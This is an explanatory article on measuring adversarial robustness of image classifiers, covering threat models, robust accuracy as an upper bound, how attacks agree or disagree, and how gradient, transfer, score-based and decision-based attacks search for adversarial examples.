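# Agreement between attack methods in measuring adversarial robustness

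## Robust accuracy and what it means for attacks to agree

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs well can still fail on an adversarial example, a correctly labelled image that has been changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can compute this share exactly for most networks in use, so evaluators run attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples,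 and report the classifier's accuracy under attack. Different attacks on the same network can produce very different accuracies.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also include the attacker's goal in the threat model. Robust accuracy concerns the untargeted goal, which the attacker achieves when the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

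Most work limits the size of the change with a norm, which measures the length of a list of numbers. Here the list holds the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the list, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than the limit. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it sets ε at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from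 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight steps.

These budgets allow different sets of images, and neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.4 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is more than twelve times the ℓ∞ budget. Accuracy under one norm therefore can't be used to confirm or refute accuracy under the other.

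Budgets are kept small because a small change should leave the image's true class the same, so any change of label is the classifier's mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too, although success under them does not guarantee robustness to other threats.

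Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or only a different model. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish three black-box settings. Transfer attacks build the perturbation on a surrogate model and apply it to the target. Score-based attacks query the target for its class probabilities, and decision-based attacks query it for only the predicted label. Attacks that query the target usually have a query budget, which caps the number of queries. White-box access remains the most common setting for evaluation because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*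 (2025).

### A minimum over all allowed changes

Write Δ for the set of changes that the threat model allows. For a test image x with correct label y, let c(x + δ) equal 1 if the classifier gives the altered image x + δ the label y, and 0 if it gives any other label. The robust score of the image is the smallest value that c takes:

r(x) = min c(x + δ), over all δ in Δ

One failure anywhere in Δ makes the score 0. Robust accuracy is the average of the scores over the N test images:

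R = [r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(x_N)] / N

Δ includes the zero perturbation, so an image that the classifier gets wrong when unaltered scores 0. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images.

An attack takes x and returns one altered image, x + δₐ. If the attack obeys the threat model, δₐ lies in Δ, so c(x + δₐ) is one of the values whose minimum is r(x), and r(x) ≤ c(x + δₐ). Averaging over images gives R ≤ Rₐ, where Rₐ is the attack estimate, the accuracy left after the attack. The two are equal only when the attack succeeds on every image for which some allowed change would succeed. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists there or the search missed it, and the estimate counts both cases as robust. This is why a stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient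 Descent* (2025) puts it.

The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge. For a classifier without random components, white-box and black-box attacks with the same Δ are two ways of searching for the same minimum, and an adversarial example counts against the model whichever search produced it. The attacker's knowledge does matter when estimating what a particular attacker could achieve. If an attack needed the model's gradients to find an adversarial image, an outsider with a thousand queries might not have found it.

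For a few small networks, the true minimum accuracy under attack is known, so we can measure how much an attack missed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) studied small convolutional networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They determined exactly which test images could be misclassified within a given budget and compared the results with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack. At a budget of 0.1, PGD left 95.89% accuracy, about a quarter of a point above the true value of 95.62%. At 0.4, on a network of the same type trained for that larger budget, PGD left 60.78%, almost ten points above the true value of 51.02%. PGD was most likely to miss images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget.

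### Why the exact value is usually out of reach

A single allowed change that alters the label is enough to show that an image is not robust, but showing that it is robust requires a proof that covers every point of a continuous region in thousands of dimensions.

The difficulty is easiest to see in networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which a solver can handle quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that avoids checking many of these combinations by deducing that some units cannot switch state, and applies it to networks of 300 units. The general problem is still NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial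 in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Approximating the answer can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest adversarial change in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to within a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neurons.

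Hard instances of exact verification need not depend on finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) let an adversary choose a network and then added random noise to every weight. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact method runs in expected polynomial time for every such starting network, even with a single hidden layer. This worst-case result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues needed only about ten hours on eight processors for a full MNIST test set, and their method also handled most test images on a network with over 100,000 units. Still, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the annual contest for verification tools, call the task an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verification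 can also supply guaranteed lower bounds, but on networks not trained for it these often fall far below the attack estimates. Published robustness figures are therefore mostly upper bounds.

### Level, ranking and inputs

Two attacks agree in level when a model has the same accuracy under both. They agree in ranking when they order a group of models the same way from most to least robust, and they agree on inputs when they succeed on the same images. Attacks that agree on inputs must also agree in level, and attacks that agree in level on every model must also agree in ranking. But two attacks can agree in level while succeeding on different images, and they can agree in ranking while disagreeing in level, as when every model's accuracy is five percentage points higher under one attack than under the other.

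Two attacks can give the same robust accuracy while fooling different inputs. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly before any attack, attack A fools images 1 to 4, and attack B fools images 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack, but only images 3 and 4 are fooled by both.

| Images | After attack A | After attack B | After both, counting any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | wrong | correct | wrong |
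| 3, 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5, 6 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy left | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but six of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. With the same two separate figures, the joint figure could have been anywhere from 20%, if the attacks had fooled eight different images, to 60%, if they had fooled the same four. Calculating it requires the results for each image, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to take the worst result for each input before averaging.

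Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on dozens of published defences. On one CIFAR-10 network from Wang and Zhang, accuracy was 29.73% under one attack and 29.10% under the strongest. It was 26.93% when an image counted as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeded. Together, the four attacks fooled 217 more of the 10,000 test images than the strongest attack did alone. The difference is often smaller. For a network from Carmon and colleagues, accuracy was 59.54% under the strongest attack and 59.53% under all four combined, a difference of one image.

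Rankings can be even less reliable. In the same experiments, one gradient attack left a network from Zhang and Xu with 71.40% accuracy and the Carmon network with 61.74%, so the first looked clearly better. The four attacks together left them with 36.45% and 59.53%. The order can also change even with the same attack. Dong and colleagues found pairs of defences that swapped places as the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps grew. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a small study, tested two attacks on an undefended network at the same nominal budget. One reduced its accuracy by 23.2 points and the other by 5.5. If each defended network is tested only against the type of attack it was trained on, the network tested against the weaker attack looks the most robust.

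### What a disagreement proves

Suppose a model has 60% accuracy under attack A and 50% under attack B. Its robust accuracy is at most 50%, because B has produced images that the model misclassifies for the other half of the test set, so 60% is an overestimate regardless of the merits of the two attacks. The verification contest uses the same logic. When one tool reports a property as proven and another reports it as violated, Ladner and colleagues require the tool claiming a violation to supply a counterexample, and accept its answer if the counterexample is valid.

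The inference holds only if both attacks keep to the same set of allowed changes and run on the same inputs. An attack with a larger budget may succeed where no adversarial example exists within the smaller one. Even a difference the size of a rounding error can matter. For the 2026 contest, the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a small numerical tolerance, because loosening the limits can turn a property that holds into one that fails. If the inputs differ, part of a gap in accuracy may be due to chance. Croce and Hein note that some of the published accuracies they compare with their own come from a subset of the test images.

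Agreement between attacks does not show that the robust accuracy they give is correct. On a network from Madry and colleagues, two of Croce and Hein's attacks each gave a robust accuracy of 44.75%, but their four attacks together gave 44.04%, so the shared figure was too high. Two attacks can agree because both found nearly every input that can be attacked successfully, or because both missed the same ones. The second explanation is more plausible when the attacks are similar, so Carlini and colleagues see little use in running several nearly identical ones. Agreement between attacks that search in different ways is better evidence, but an untried attack could still lower the figure.

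### Converting success rates

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of the accuracy left, and the two convert into each other only if the denominator is known. Let N be the number of test images, M the number that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and K the number of those M on which the attack succeeds. Clean accuracy is C = M/N and the attack estimate is Rₐ = (M − K)/N. Then:

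- if the success rate is S = K/M, a share of the correctly classified images, Rₐ = C × (1 − S);
- if the success rate is T = K/N, a share of all images, Rₐ = C − T.

If a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those 80, the attack estimate is 40%. The success rate is 50% by the first convention (40 of 80) and 40% by the second (40 of 100). If the convention isn't stated, "50% success" against this classifier could mean an attack estimate of 40% or 30%.

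Definitions of success also vary. Dong and colleagues divide by M for untargeted attacks but by N for targeted ones, where only the chosen wrong label counts. The attack estimate can't be computed from a targeted rate, because an image that ends up in some other wrong class counts as a failed attack but is still a classifier error. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every image whose predicted label changes, including images the classifier already had wrong. This rate equals one minus the remaining accuracy only if clean accuracy is 100%. In the example above, an attack that also moved 10 of the 20 initially wrong images to a different wrong label would score 50% by this count, but the attack estimate would still be 40%.

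## How white-box and black-box attacks search

Robust accuracy is calculated from whether labels are correct, but a label alone gives an attack little information about how to change the input. It usually stays correct across many small changes and then flips all at once. Most attacks therefore track a loss, a number computed from the class scores that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. White-box attacks use the gradient of the loss to find changes that increase it. Black-box attacks estimate a gradient from the model's outputs, try random changes, or use the gradient of a different model.

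Researchers measure the computation a white-box attack uses by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes an image's class scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient. For black-box attacks, they count queries, each of which requires the model's owner to run one forward pass.

Attacks also differ in what they look for. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

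- fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to a wrong label for x + δ.

A fixed-budget attack returns one image inside the budget, and its result applies to that budget. A minimum-norm attack returns the nearest adversarial example it found, so a single run gives an accuracy estimate for every budget ε. If the smallest changes found for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, the estimated accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.03 and 25% at 0.04.

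A fixed-budget attack can also find the smallest perturbation that fools a model if the evaluator repeats it at different budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) used such a search to compare fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on equal terms. The repetition requires more computation. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, an attack that normally takes a single gradient step used about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image.

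### Gradient steps within a fixed budget

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values, then shifts every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

If the loss were linear, no other ℓ∞ attack could raise it more. A change δ would raise the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which can be large even though each pixel changes very little. If the absolute gradient values average 0.05 over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 raises the loss by about 4.8.

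FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass. In one of the paper's tests, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper presents the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. Where the loss is curved within the budget, though, the gradient at the original image can point the wrong way for part of the step, and FGSM cannot correct its direction because it computes the gradient only once.

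Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the ℓ∞ update as

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

where gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ, α is the step size, and P is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. In the ℓ∞ norm, P clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. For ℓ2 attacks, the usual step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a standard length, and P shrinks any change longer than ε. The attack climbs the loss despite its name, which comes from treating the task as descent on the negative loss.

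PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and evaluators often run it several times from different points. The attack counts as successful on an image if any run fools the model. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps from each of five starting points require 500 forward and 500 backward passes. The best image may come before the last step, but Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the image from the last step.

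A gradient method can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than somewhere else in the budget. Mądry and colleagues examined this risk by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten test images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for each image were similar, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods rarely reach them.

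Later results weaken the conjecture, at least for PGD with a fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including some from Mądry and colleagues. At every step size they tried, the loss levelled off below the value they reached with a different step-size rule. The closely grouped losses could therefore partly reflect a limit that all the runs shared.

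That different rule is Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed so that the user has to choose only the number of iterations. It adds momentum, carrying over part of the previous move into the next one. For an ℓ∞ attack, each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step u and then mixes it with the last move:

uₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(gₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75 (uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At preset checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve it. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and can refine its search more often towards the end. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

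- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, the attack takes 19 steps, so the step size halves if 14 or fewer of them raised the loss. The second condition catches runs in which the loss keeps rising and falling without overall progress. After each halving, the search restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because small steps are most useful near the best candidate.

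Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended models, giving every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left lower accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. Its average advantage was small. Across all the models, it left 54.00% accuracy, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often did best. Auto-PGD's main benefit is that the evaluator doesn't have to find a good step size for each model. On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse, PGD worked best with steps of 2ε, which Croce and Hein liken to an informed random search.

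### Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses

PGD and Auto-PGD can climb any loss that has a gradient, and the choice affects what they find. Let z₁, …, z_K be the class scores, or logits, before the network converts them to probabilities, and let y be the correct class. The three common losses are:

- cross-entropy: CE = −z_y + log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) );
- Carlini-Wagner: CW = −z_y + m, where m is the highest score of any wrong class;
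- difference of logits ratio: DLR = −(z_y − m) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, so raising it lowers the model's confidence in that class. A high cross-entropy doesn't always mean a wrong label, because the correct class can have a low probability and still be the most probable class. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score, so it is negative when the label is correct and positive when it is wrong. The DLR loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, has the same sign but divides this difference by another difference between scores.

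The denominator matters because scores on different scales can produce the same decisions. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which class scores highest, so robust accuracy stays the same, but an attack's loss may change. The table shows this for three classes, with the correct class first.

| Scores | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
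| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 (10 added to each) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 (each multiplied by 10) | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

All three losses are unchanged by a shift, but only DLR is unchanged by rescaling.

For cross-entropy, rescaling can also change the gradient's direction. The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the scores, where each wrong class is weighted by its probability and the correct class by its probability minus one. As the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, every weight approaches zero. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow, as has happened on some defended models. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the Carlini-Wagner gradient ten times longer but doesn't change its direction, so the sign steps of an ℓ∞ attack stay the same. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling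 could still cause numerical problems for this loss.

The DLR denominator also steers the attack towards a single wrong class. While the model still classifies the image correctly, the loss is higher when the second-highest score is close to the top and the third is well below. Because the denominator uses the third-highest score, the loss doesn't work for a two-class model.

On the 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss made more difference on average than replacing well-tuned PGD with Auto-PGD. DLR was also less prone to large failures than the Carlini-Wagner loss, which left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR on individual models but never more than 5 points less. For models trained to resist ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

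### Trying one wrong class at a time

An untargeted attack can push towards one wrong class for its whole run when another would have been easier to reach. Evaluators can avoid this by running a targeted attack on several wrong classes in turn and counting any wrong label as a success. The target then only guides the search, and the result is still an ordinary attack estimate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for targeting every class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

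Croce and Hein's targeted version of DLR replaces the best wrong class with the target class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / [ z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ]

The loss also stays the same when the scores are shifted or rescaled. Its denominator includes the fourth-highest score because, without it, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the correct class scored highest and the target class third-highest. The loss would then be constant and its gradient zero.

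In the tests, the targeted attack aimed for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. It gave lower accuracy than the untargeted attack in almost every comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, sometimes by a wide margin. A network from Kim and Wang had 48.41% accuracy under untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version. The targeted attack made nine runs per image and the untargeted attack five, so the extra runs may explain part of the difference. On most of the MNIST models, the untargeted attack gave the lower accuracy.

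### Minimum-norm attacks

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack combines the size of the change and the attacker's goal in one formula. For a target class t, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target's score, or zero if the target leads. The weight c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays near the original image and never changes the label, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target class with a bigger change than necessary. The attack therefore looks for a suitable c by binary search. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds with 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 forward and backward passes for one image and one target. They found that far fewer steps were usually enough to get close to the best result.

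Carlini and Wagner also tried other choices of f, including cross-entropy. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the cross-entropy version needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the difference between scores. Both versions always succeeded, so the figures measure only how close their adversarial examples were to the original images. Carlini and Wagner attribute the larger change to the weight c. The gradient of cross-entropy was tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

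DeepFool finds nearby adversarial examples much more cheaply. It treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates where the nearest boundary with another class would lie, and moves there. Real networks are not linear, so it repeats the calculation until the label changes, then stops. For a wrong class l, the estimated distance to the boundary is

d = |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖

with the ℓ1 norm in the denominator when the attacker measures changes in ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 changes. If the correct class leads by 2 and the ℓ1 norm is 100, the estimated ℓ∞ distance is 0.02. DeepFool's weakness is that nothing draws it back towards the original image, so the first wrong label it reaches may be farther away than necessary.

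The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) adds that pull. As described by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, each iteration has four steps:

1. Approximate the boundary with each wrong class as a flat surface and select the nearest one.
2. Find the closest points on that surface to both the current image and the original image, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
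3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly past the surface to make a wrong label more likely.
4. If the label is now wrong, save the image if it is the closest found so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original.

The weight on the original's projection depends on how far the current image is from the surface compared with the original, and is capped at a small value (0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10). Moving back after each success lets the attack follow the boundary towards the original image instead of stopping at the first crossing. After the last iteration, the attack uses three more forward passes to search the line between the best adversarial example and the original for a closer crossing.

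FAB has no step size to tune. Rescaling the scores does not affect it, because the scores and their gradients change by the same factor, which cancels in the formula for d. However, FAB depends on the flat approximation being good near the boundary. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, although finding the nearest boundary requires a gradient for every class. For datasets with many classes, a targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen wrong class.

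FAB's extra work makes it a stronger attack than DeepFool. Over 30 combinations of model and ℓ∞ budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 58.81% under DeepFool, 46.07% under PGD with 100 restarts and 45.47% under FAB with 100 restarts. PGD was slightly stronger than FAB on a reduced version of ImageNet, where accuracy with 10 restarts each was 26.91% under PGD and 27.83% under FAB. FAB was faster for testing several budgets. For five budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900, though PGD would have taken less time if it had skipped images already fooled at a smaller budget.

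Fixed-budget attacks can also be competitive at finding the smallest change. In *AttackBench*, Auto-PGD combined with a search over ε was among the best ℓ∞ attacks, ahead of several methods designed to minimise the norm. Whether an attack is designed to use a fixed budget or to minimise distance is therefore a poor guide to how good its estimate will be.

### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack can still use gradients, because its search runs on a surrogate model. It works only if the surrogate and the target make similar mistakes, which is more likely if they were trained on similar data or share an architecture. The attacker doesn't query the target during the search and only submits the final input to it, but must obtain or train the surrogate and supply the compute to run it.

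*SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, groups the ways of making transfer more likely. Some attacks smooth the gradients over successive steps, for instance with momentum, so the search doesn't follow the surrogate's quirks. Others compute gradients on randomly resized or otherwise altered copies of the image. An attacker can also disrupt the surrogate's internal features instead of its final scores, attack several surrogates at once, or train a generator, a network that produces the altered image directly.

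Researchers often compare transfer attacks after the same number of iterations, but Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares more about running time. When they gave attacks equal time, some completed more iterations and succeeded more often.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that an image is robust. The adversarial example found for the surrogate might not affect the target, while the target has others. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack but about 64% under transfer attacks. Transfer is even harder when the attack aims for a particular wrong class, because both models have to make the same mistake.

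### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who can query the target for class probabilities can estimate its gradient directly. The obvious method, used by the ZOO attack, is to move each pixel value up and down slightly and compare the results. This takes many queries for large images. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 pixel values, so estimating one full gradient with two queries per value would take 536,406 queries.

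Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all the pixels at once. The attack draws n random directions v₁, …, vₙ from a normal distribution and queries the model on both sides of the current image along each one. With F as the quantity the attacker wants to increase, the estimated gradient is

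g ≈ [1 / (2nσ)] · Σ [ F(x + σvᵢ) − F(x − σvᵢ) ] · vᵢ

where σ sets how far away the queries are. A direction along which F rises counts positively, one along which F falls counts negatively, and steeper slopes count for more. The attack then uses the estimate in place of the true gradient in PGD. With a limit of 10,000 queries and 100 queries per estimate, it can take 100 steps. More queries per estimate would make each step more accurate but leave fewer steps.

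Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) works in nearly the same way. For each random direction, it changes every pixel by the same amount, choosing up or down at random for each pixel, instead of drawing the changes from a normal distribution. It also uses two queries per direction.

Both methods rely on a few random directions being enough to estimate the general slope around the image. NES estimates the gradient of F averaged over noisy copies of the image, which can differ from the gradient at the image. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the performance of NES varied between networks, probably because its estimates are unstable on networks that are not smooth. *NATTACK*'s own method adjusts a probability distribution around the image until samples from the distribution are likely to be adversarial, instead of estimating the image's gradient.

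Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on an undefended ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a random target class for each of 1,000 images. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They allowed up to a million queries per image, so the success rate doesn't show what an attacker limited to a few thousand could achieve.

### Random search with Square Attack

Square Attack proposes a random change to the image, queries the model once, and keeps the change only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, so it needs no gradient estimate. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) made this procedure efficient by choosing changes that tend to disrupt image classifiers.

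The ℓ∞ version starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by ε. Each later step picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image. Every value therefore stays ε away from the original throughout the search, except where it reaches the limits of 0 or 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful ℓ∞ attacks usually change values by the full ε, and because they had found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to stripes and squares.

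The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD reduces its steps. With 10,000 queries, the area of the square halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If the first squares cover 80% of a CIFAR-10 image, they measure 29 × 29 pixels and the last ones 2 × 2. When Croce and Hein included Square Attack in their 2020 ensemble, AutoAttack, they kept this schedule but stopped at 5,000 queries, so the smallest squares on CIFAR-10 were 4 × 4.

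In the ℓ2 version, all the pixels share one budget, so the attack can't change each pixel independently. It removes the existing change from one randomly chosen window and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in another.

On undefended ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. Because it only compares scores, it can also work where gradients are useless. But if the model rounded its scores so coarsely that most of the squares it tried left them unchanged, the search would have little to guide it. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of the method converges for smooth functions, but one of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for the squares that the ℓ∞ attack uses, so the evidence that the attack works well is mostly experimental.

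### Decision-based attacks

If the model returns only a label, a small change to the image usually leaves the output the same. Decision-based attacks therefore tend to start from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or a picture of another class. They then move towards the original while keeping the label different. Most are minimum-norm attacks, and they differ mainly in how they choose the next move.

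The Boundary attack, the earliest of the three main examples, takes a random walk. Each proposal moves a little along the boundary and a little towards the original, and the attack accepts it if the label is still wrong. Testing a proposal takes only one or two queries, but the attack needs many of them because each accepted proposal makes little progress.

HopSkipJump uses the model's labels to estimate a direction that leads away from the region of correct labels. Starting from a point on the boundary of that region, it queries the model on a batch of slightly altered copies and records which ones are labeled wrongly. It estimates the direction by adding up the changes that led to wrong labels and subtracting those that led to correct ones. It then takes a step in that direction and finds a new boundary point by binary search along the line to the original input. Each iteration uses queries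 for both the batch and the binary search, and the estimate is most useful where the boundary is fairly smooth.

RayS, an ℓ∞ attack, searches only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. It looks for the direction with the shortest distance to a wrong label, flipping the signs of large blocks of pixels at first and smaller blocks later. It tests each new direction with one query at the shortest successful distance found so far. If the label there is still correct, it discards the direction. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find the new, shorter distance. RayS doesn't need a smooth decision boundary, but it relies on block flips leading to better directions.

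An attack that receives only labels can need many more queries than one that also receives scores. Ilyas and colleagues adapted their NES attack to labels by querying many noisy copies of an image and using the target class's average rank in place of its score. With only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. With the top label's probability as well, it succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Later label-only attacks are much more efficient, so the 2.7 million figure reflects an early method as well as the lack of scores.

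More information doesn't always produce a stronger attack in practice. Suya and colleagues developed an attack for models that return scores for only their top few classes. It beat earlier attacks in that setting but did worse than the best label-only attacks, which an attacker with the scores could also run. The label-only attacks were stronger because researchers had put more work into that setting.

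Decision-based estimates are also sensitive to the query budget. The attack starts with a change much larger than ε and gradually shrinks it. If the queries run out before the change is within ε, the image counts as robust, even if the attack was still making progress.

### Combining surrogates with queries

Hybrid attacks use a surrogate to reduce the number of queries, and Suya and colleagues distinguish two main types. In the first, the attacker uses the surrogate to improve a query-based attack, either by starting from an image that already fools the surrogate or by using its gradient to choose more promising directions than random ones. In the second, the attacker uses queries to improve the surrogate, either by training it further on the target's outputs or by adjusting the weight of each model in a group of surrogates, and then runs a transfer attack.

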